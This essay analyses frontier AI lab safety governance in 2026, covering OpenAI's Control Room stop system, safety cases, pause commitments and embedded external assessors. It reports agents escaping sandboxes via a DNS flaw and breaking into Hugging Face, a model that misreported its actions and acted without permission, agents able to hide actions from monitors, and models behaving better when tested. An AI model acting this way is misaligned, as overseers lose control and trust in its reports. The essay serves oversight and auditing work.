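OpenAI has since described its safeguards more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the model can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, it is available to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

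OpenAI uses different safeguards at each stage of a model's development. During training, it does not yet trust the model to behave as intended, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. The biggest change comes when employees start using the model, which then gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on classifiers, but still monitors all use of its frontier models.

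The table sorts the main statements by what it would take to check them.

| What OpenAI says it does | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| **Checkable from public evidence** | |
| Publishes test results when it releases a frontier model | Look for the document |
| Has outside parties test its most capable models before release | Look for the testers' own reports |
| **Checkable with access to the company** | |
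| Trains frontier models with no live internet access | Inspect the network and try to get out |
| Monitors all internal deployments that use tools | Compare the list of model runs with the monitoring records |
| Stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order | Issue stop orders and time them |
| Holds a safety review before each stage | Ask for the dated record of each review |
| **Only described** | |
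| Judges whether the combined protections are sufficient | No public standard to compare the judgement with |
| Attacks its own research systems continuously with its strongest models | An assessor could confirm the attacks, but there is no public pass mark |
| Has decisions that "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group | Any number of reviews would fit, including none |

Most of the specific statements fall in the middle group, so their value to the public depends on whether OpenAI lets assessors in. The promise about internet access is a partial exception. An agent that escapes may leave traces on other people's servers, so an outsider could prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, but not that it had kept it.

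The statement about monitoring tool use is also well made, because it covers all internal deployments of that kind and a single unmonitored one would refute it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adds roughly 20% to the computing power a job needs. A company under pressure to save money could quietly monitor less, which is a good reason for an assessor to count the runs.

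### What the 35 seconds leaves out

The 35-second limit applies to Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on November 9. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job has an identification number. Before the model produces more output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A stop order withdraws that permission. The software stores recent permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests, so stopping can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

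The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, and most of the delay may already have passed by then. On September 20 an agent in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's DNS settings (DNS matches internet names to addresses) and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The times 日本時事新聞 gives for that incident show that the 35 seconds would cover only a small part of the response.

| Step | Time taken |
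|---|---|
| From the agent's action to an alert | Up to 15 minutes |
| From the alert to the start of a human review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of the review to the end of the job | More than 2 hours |
| From a stop order to the end of output, under Control Room | Up to 35 seconds |

It is unclear how staff divided those two hours between making the decision and carrying it out. If they spent most of that time deciding, Control Room would have made little difference. OpenAI has dealt with part of the problem by making jobs stop automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For other suspicious behaviour, a useful commitment would limit the total time from the model's action to the end of its output.

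A large group of agents can do a lot of work in 35 seconds. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, and that many agents do about 97 hours of work between them in that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that the underlying research process can continue after a stop order, although it can't get any more output from the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system, or figures on how often it stops jobs and how often a false alert is the cause.

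### Safety cases

A safety case explains why a set of safeguards should be enough, which a list of them does not. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For a training run, the claim might be that the agents cannot reach the internet. The argument might be that an agent would have to get through a sandbox, a virtual machine and the network's outer boundary, and that each of these would stop it. The evidence might be that OpenAI's strongest models spent 500 hours trying to get out and failed.

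According to OpenAI, a company could claim that a misaligned model is unable to do serious harm by itself, that it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm, or that human and AI overseers would catch it in time. The first claim gets harder to defend as models improve, so companies will have to rely more on the other two. The evidence for good behaviour is weaker, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

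The incidents of 2026 suggest that a safety case can fail for reasons other than poor evidence. The developer may overlook a route, as OpenAI overlooked the DNS flaw, or assume something false about the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

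Layers of protection can also share a weakness. Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the same misconfigured setting causes both to fail, they will fail together once in 100, and the second layer adds nothing. After the September incident, OpenAI put blocks in two layers that it describes as independent, and an assessor should check carefully whether they are.

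On September 29, OpenAI proposed that companies prepare a safety case before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Several senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The leaders in charge of the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

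OpenAI did not claim to meet this standard already. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The guidelines also would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation.

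By November the requirement had broadened. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, and OpenAI counts evaluations as research jobs. This closes the gap on paper, but outsiders still can't tell how good a safety case must be for OpenAI to approve it, or whether the company has ever rejected one.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that listing known risks and answering each in turn leaves unlisted risks unaddressed. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right, because a safety case that relies on the model's good behaviour is wrong once the model tries to escape.

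### What a pause commitment should state

If a company cannot make its safety case, it should stop. A commitment to stop is testable only if it specifies a trigger, a scope, a duration and a condition for restarting. Companies usually define the trigger most clearly and the restart condition least.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommended in voluntary guidance published on October 16 that developers start or resume training only if "senior leadership is satisfied with the risk levels", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This leaves the decision to company leaders. The agencies also recommended that companies confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents, and this is much easier to check than whether executives are satisfied.

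An invented clause for an incident like September's might read:

> If a model in training reaches a network we meant to keep it off, we will stop all training and tool-using evaluation of models at least as capable as that one within one hour. We will not restart until we have published the cause and an outside tester has tried and failed to repeat the escape. If the stop lasts more than 30 days, we will publish a progress report every month.

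Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a fairly complete pause commitment. The company would pause if it lacked adequate protections for the next capability level and resume once they were in place. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that unconditional pledge with one that applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

The new condition may rarely apply. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei, in announcing a later delay, said US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic will almost never have to pause. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic could clarify the condition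 by stating how many months it considers significant.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework has no such condition on its halt for Critical models, but it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

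If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival released an equally capable model with filters that stopped 60%, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 61%. If the rival then weakened its filters to 40%, OpenAI could follow to 41%. The condition about overall risk would constrain OpenAI less and less, because its model adds less risk when the rival's is more dangerous. If every developer had this clause, none could be the first to weaken its filters, since each would have to keep them stronger than those of a developer that had already weakened its own. But if even one developer lacked the clause, it could weaken its filters first, and all the others could then follow.

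The public announcement is the most valuable part of the clause, but OpenAI can avoid it. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient in an ordinary case, it considers, among other things, the risk already present from other companies' models. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

Google DeepMind says that its measures depend on similar protection elsewhere. This is true for some dangers, because a criminal who wants help with an attack will use the least protected model that is good enough.

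OpenAI's experience supports Anthropic's argument that a company pausing alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's continued speed. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30 that it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared thresholds that all developers would have to justify crossing, so that careful companies do not lose out.

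How much a lone pause helps depends on where the danger comes from. It does little about criminals using AI, because they can go to another supplier. It does much more to stop a company's own models from escaping during training. If OpenAI had paused in June, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face in July, whatever Meta or Google was doing. A pause also prevents the theft of new model weights, because a model that was never trained has none to steal. A rival's recklessness does not excuse carelessness about these internal dangers, so a commitment to pause over them should have no clause about rivals.

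Amodei's "Race to the Top" offers another reason for a company to act alone, which is that rivals may adopt its good practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this can happen but replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more capable models faster. He thinks this is a bad trade if the practices that spread are still inadequate. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's September essay also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though some of that coordination would need government support to be legal, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

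### Did the pauses of 2026 follow a written rule?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without waiting for an agreement.

| Decision | Scope | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run also on hold | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | To strengthen research security, monitoring and evidence of alignment |
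| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of one model | Permanent for that version | More deception and more unauthorised action in tests |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | To improve security and alignment |

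The August pause comes closest to following a written trigger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* connects it to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattack. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

But OpenAI described the decision as temporarily slowing "the pace of scaling" and continued smaller training runs and evaluations, which is narrower than a halt to development. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it needed the smaller runs to find out whether its safeguards worked. However, the framework does not specify how much evidence triggers the halt or which work may continue, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI complied with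 the clause or improvised.

The framework had no written trigger for the September pause. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework requires it to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to halt, so OpenAI did more than it had promised. According to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this was the company's second pause in three months, and training resumed without internet access. The framework could have included that restriction in advance as a condition for restarting.

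GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue a task without the user's permission, she said, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as a normal business one, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

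The framework tracks the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself, but not deception. It does call for safeguards against misalignment when a model is highly capable at cyberattack, and a model that misreports its actions would weaken any claim that those safeguards were working. OpenAI may have reasoned that way internally, but the reasons it gave in public sound more like a judgement about quality than the application of a rule.

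Anthropic's delay was the most discretionary, since Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted it. Smaller research continues, and the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has moved dozens of technical staff from other work to safety and related areas, and is moving more than 100 others. But the delay has no fixed end, and Anthropic has not published a condition for restarting.

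Outsiders also have trouble confirming the delay. Tech Trenches, a sceptical technology blog, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see when training starts. The best evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26, in which the company told investors it had recently decided to delay a new base model by more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, the blog's author accepts that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus also shows that the company made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei announced it.

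OpenAI and Anthropic were sometimes more cautious than their frameworks required, but neither framework has a clause that would make the company do the same again. Discretion let OpenAI respond to an agent that questioned a chatbot through DNS, a case no one had written a rule for. But a company may be less cautious if the next decision falls just before a product launch or when a competitor is ahead. A company can keep its freedom to pause for any reason and still turn each pause into a minimum rule for the next similar case.

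### Who can say no

Discretionary decisions depend heavily on the people who make them. A framework should name the person who decides, give someone else a veto, provide a route for objections, involve the board, and protect staff who report concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up most of these measures, in different ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
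| Veto | Several senior leaders over training runs, under the September guidelines; a board committee over releases | Either approver, if both must agree |
| Objections | Any employee, through the Raising Concerns Policy | Anonymous reports by staff |
| Board | Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive decisions |
| Staff protection | Left to the Raising Concerns Policy | Protection from retaliation and limits on non-disparagement agreements, in the 2025 policy |

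Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the company's leaders can overrule it. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which encourages it to ask for less. In its favour, OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees, but not the public, therefore have a chance of finding out that leaders overruled the experts.

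Anthropic gives its safety officer a share in the decision. If the officer and the chief executive must both sign, the officer can block a model that the chief executive wants to release, which is more power than OpenAI's advisers have. But the officer also shares responsibility for every approval and so has a reason to defend it later. A company could avoid both the advisers' limited power and the officer's conflict of interest by giving the veto to someone who takes no part in preparing the assessment.

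OpenAI's board committee may be the strongest check in the table. It can delay a model's release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' Dutch report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. But that power applies to releases, and OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 involved models in research. The White House accord that six companies signed in September calls for an independent board-level committee to review reports on each company's internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcing the accord.

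### The security warnings at OpenAI

According to Duball's summary, The New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails the newspaper saw showed executives calling for faster testing of models, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

This is one newspaper's account and warrants some caution. Employees of a large company raise many concerns, and after an accident the ones that came true are easy to find. It would be more informative to know how many warnings OpenAI's staff gave that year, how many the company acted on, and whether anyone used the formal route. OpenAI promises in its framework to "track and appropriately investigate" reports that it may be violating the policy, so it should have a record of any made through that route.

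The formal route might not have helped even if staff had used it. The framework sets no deadline for answering a concern and does not require work to pause during an investigation. The route covers possible violations of the framework, and a concern about the security of a test environment may not have seemed to qualify. The Safety Advisory Group mainly reviews models before deployment, so an unreleased research model that the company had underestimated might never have reached it. The board committee's power over releases would not have applied either.

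The newer rules would have given the objectors a better chance. An evaluation with agents now needs an approved safety case, which should include a security engineer's doubts. The September guidelines also let staff dissent by explaining in advance how a run could go wrong. But if executives are in a hurry, whoever approves the safety case will feel the same pressure as whoever ignored the emails.

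A framework could deal with this directly:

> If a member of our security team objects in writing to a test or training run, the run will wait until the head of security has answered in writing. If the two still disagree after two working days, the board's safety committee will decide. Every three months we will publish the number of objections, how many we overruled, and how long each run waited.

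Cautious engineers could use this right to hold up a lot of research. Limiting it to the security team and setting a short deadline would reduce the delays, and the published figures would show whether people were abusing the right. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, much longer than two working days.

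## How outsiders check whether a commitment was kept

A company that publishes how many safety objections it overruled is reporting on itself, so someone else has to check the count. Outsiders do several kinds of work for developers, and journalists tend to call all of them audits.

In an evaluation, the outsider measures something, usually what a model can do. Mythos Preview's six completions of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, for example, are some evidence of how dangerous the model is but don't show whether Anthropic kept a promise. In a compliance audit, the outsider compares what the company did with the commitments in its framework. An auditor could find that a company followed every procedure and still have no opinion on whether its model was safe to release. Assurance is for people who cannot see the evidence, such as customers, insurers or ministers. The outsider gives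 them a conclusion and states how far they can rely on it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, and publish a conclusion with a stated level of confidence. Auditors would need deep access to non-public information.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive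 their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to work inside AI companies when it wrote the paper. The Hugging Face break-in still supports the conclusion, because no test of a finished model could have caught an attack that happened earlier in development.

### One clause, audited step by step

OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Suppose a company makes that promise in its framework:

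> We monitor every internal deployment of our frontier models that uses tools.

An audit of this clause would go through seven steps: scope, criteria, access, evidence, finding, publication and follow-up. The figures below are invented.

The scope is the part of the company and the period that the auditor will examine, which in this example is all tool-using runs from July to September. An audit of internal deployments alone could have given OpenAI a clean result for the same quarter in which its unmonitored agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI counts evaluations as research, not deployment. A good auditor would point out this gap even though it lies outside the clause being audited.

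The criteria define what counts as keeping the promise, and the auditor and the company should agree on them before anyone looks at a log. "Monitor" could mean that software stores a record, that a classifier reads the record, or that a person responds to the classifier's alerts. If the criteria don't specify which, the company could comply by storing logs that nobody opens. The auditor and the company could agree, for example, that a separate program must read every action within 15 minutes and be able to alert a person on duty.

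The auditor needs access to two lists from different teams. The first is the monitoring team's record of the runs it watched. The second is a list of everything that ran, which should come from the scheduler (the system that assigns jobs to chips) because the monitoring team cannot list runs it doesn't know about.

The main evidence comes from comparing the scheduler's list of runs with the monitoring team's records. If the scheduler lists 2,000,000 runs and the monitoring team has records of 1,999,940, the company has to explain the other 60. The auditor also has to check that the scheduler's list is complete. If the chips worked for 10 million hours and the listed runs account for 9.9 million, the remaining 100,000 hours could be maintenance or unlisted runs. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting. They consider it technically difficult and expect less intensive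 audits to have to take the company's word for how it used its chips.

Checking a random sample would take less work but provide much weaker evidence. If the auditor picked 2,995 runs and found that the company had monitored them all, that would give 95% confidence that it missed fewer than one run in 1,000. Out of two million runs, almost 2,000 could still be unmonitored. If 60 were unmonitored, the sample would have only about a 9% chance of including any of them. A sample therefore cannot confirm that the company monitored every run, though finding one unmonitored run would disprove it. Sampling works better if the auditor focuses on places where unmonitored runs are most likely, such as a newly built computing cluster or a contractor's account.

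A run can also count as monitored even if the monitor never reads some of its actions. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found such a fault in OpenAI's monitoring system last summer. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from the monitor. An auditor who only counted runs would have missed this, so the auditor should compare the number of actions that the tools themselves recorded with the number that the monitor read.

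Interviews are most useful for finding exceptions. Monitoring uses extra computing power, so a team short of chips has a motive to switch it off. The auditor can ask engineers what they do when the monitor crashes, who can exempt a job from monitoring, and when someone last did so. If an engineer describes a weekend without monitoring, the auditor can check the logs from that weekend. Denials are only weak evidence that monitoring never lapsed, even if ten engineers agree.

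| Evidence | Supports the claim | Refutes it or casts doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's list and monitoring records | Every run is in both | A run is missing from the monitoring records |
| Action counts from the tools | The monitor read the same number | The monitor read fewer |
| Computing time | Listed runs and maintenance explain all of it | Nobody can explain a large remainder |
| 300 harmless rule violations that the auditor plants | All 300 cause an alert | Several cause none |
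| Private interviews | Staff describe only exemptions that the company logged | Staff describe an exemption that the company did not log |

The finding should answer the question that the clause raises, and then say how much the answer matters:

> The company did not keep this commitment. It ran 60 of 2,000,000 deployments without monitoring, all in one test cluster between August 3 and 9. We read the agents' own logs for these runs and found no harmful actions. We could not account for 1% of computing time.

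The company broke its commitment even though it monitored 99.997% of its runs, because it had promised to monitor every run. It could have promised to monitor 99.99%, which would have allowed 200 unmonitored runs and been just as easy to check.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors give the full report to the board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publish a summary or redacted version. The company can correct factual errors before publication but should not influence the conclusion. Auditors should then test whether the company fixed the faults they found. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified this when they published. Auditors should also say when a finding expires, because companies change their software so often that a correct finding can become misleading within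 weeks.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at OpenAI, and many co-authors listed most of these tools in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020. They argued that developers should make claims precise enough for others to check and help build the means of checking them. Their list included third-party audits, audit trails that let outsiders reconstruct what a system did, and precise measurement of computing power. They didn't know how third-party audits would work or who would fund them, so they asked for a task force to study both questions.

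Brundage's later paper with 47 co-authors explains in much more detail how audits would work. It appeared in January 2026, the month he launched AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and auditors have to take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What a reader may conclude | What could still be wrong |
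|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system | Hidden abilities; practice that differs from the documents; anything the company concealed |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; deliberate fraud |
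| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including model weights, with continuous monitoring and any relevant employee | The company has no major undisclosed training run, and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Sophisticated deception, for example through tampered monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company complied even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

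To check the monitoring clause, an AAL-1 auditor would read the company's policy, interview a few people and accept a written statement that the monitoring covers everything. At AAL-2, the auditor would check samples of the logs and ask staff about exemptions. The auditor would have both complete lists and a reliable account of the computing time only at AAL-3. Verifying the word "every" therefore requires an AAL-3 audit, or something close to it for that one clause. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, the auditor would assume the company may be hiding chips.

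Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not think the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were feasible yet, but guessed that with early investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They described their cost figures as very uncertain.

The level measures the auditor's confidence in its findings, which is easy to confuse with the company's safety. For example, an AAL-3 auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

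An audit at any level can reach the wrong conclusion about a company even when its findings about the part it examined are correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier internal model runs with wider permissions. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. Or the company may protect its public service well but store its model weights insecurely. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

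Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations stand to get more work and influence if auditing spreads. The paper's best evidence that outside checks help is that British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release. This supports testing by skilled outsiders with good access, but it is weaker evidence that auditing a whole company would work, since nobody had tried it.

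### The assessors at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside OpenAI as embedded assessors, instead of testing its models from outside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

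| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour; approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | After redactions |
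| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training to find and fix faults | "Deep access", without much public detail | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

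Apollo's task is the closest to an audit of specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that assessors try to verify or falsify what developers claim about safety, and in the pilot Apollo has four claims to test. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single attempt would refute. Another, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, is harder to judge because a failure to elicit it could mean that the tests were weak.

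thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms at length. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They help readers a great deal, because a report that lists what the assessors could not see is much harder to mistake for a clean bill of health.

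The nonprofit research lab Transluce published similar details in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also get the unredacted report. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

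### What the critics said, and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Those two are presumably Apollo and Transluce. According to the NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An engineer without that approval therefore could not discuss an unmonitored weekend with Apollo without OpenAI's involvement.

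Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to one another. Their messages show whether work went the way policies and safety cases say it should. A message such as "turn the monitor off until Monday" would be better evidence of whether the company kept the monitoring clause than any document it wrote for an auditor.

METR's job is smaller than the one it proposed in October. OpenAI admits this in a footnote, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. The magazine also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they examine. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.

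Apollo, METR and Transluce will test claims about models, monitors and tests, and Goodfire will help improve training. This work is valuable, but thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That leaves OpenAI's Preparedness Framework without a compliance audit. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, which might come closer to such an audit, but they had not settled its scope.

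According to thezvi, OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. All three researchers criticised the new terms. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

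OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

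Short pilots are a reasonable start, and OpenAI voluntarily named four credible critics and gave them access. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why that access fell short of what Altman had promised, or why Anthropic could offer more a month earlier. A right to request an interview is also weaker than a right to hold one in private, because the company learns who wants to talk to whom.

### What Anthropic has arranged

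Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

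METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, whose access is more limited. Anthropic is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need permission. When "an independent evaluator" has reviewed Anthropic, the evaluator's tier therefore matters, because Anthropic may have allowed a lowest-tier report to be published only because it liked the report.

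A developer that sees a test can train its model to pass it. Google DeepMind has worked on this problem, and MINT Lab describes a pilot with AVERI in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

### The reports so far

The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November had barely started, and Transluce's staff were not due until December. But outsiders have published a few reports from earlier work.

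In its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's threshold for automated research. That review is the best evidence that an invited outsider can disagree in public. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report and is now reviewing the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring system ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, so the findings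 describe it as it was on or before July 21. Despite these restrictions, the researchers found several faults, which OpenAI then said it had patched.

The assessors who investigated the Hugging Face attack had too little time. According to Mother Jones, three researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors may have to use AI when a company's agents produce more text than people can read, but they should then check a sample of the AI's work by hand and publish the error rate.

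### Who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could easily be worse in AI auditing, because there are fewer frontier AI developers than large companies that need financial audits.

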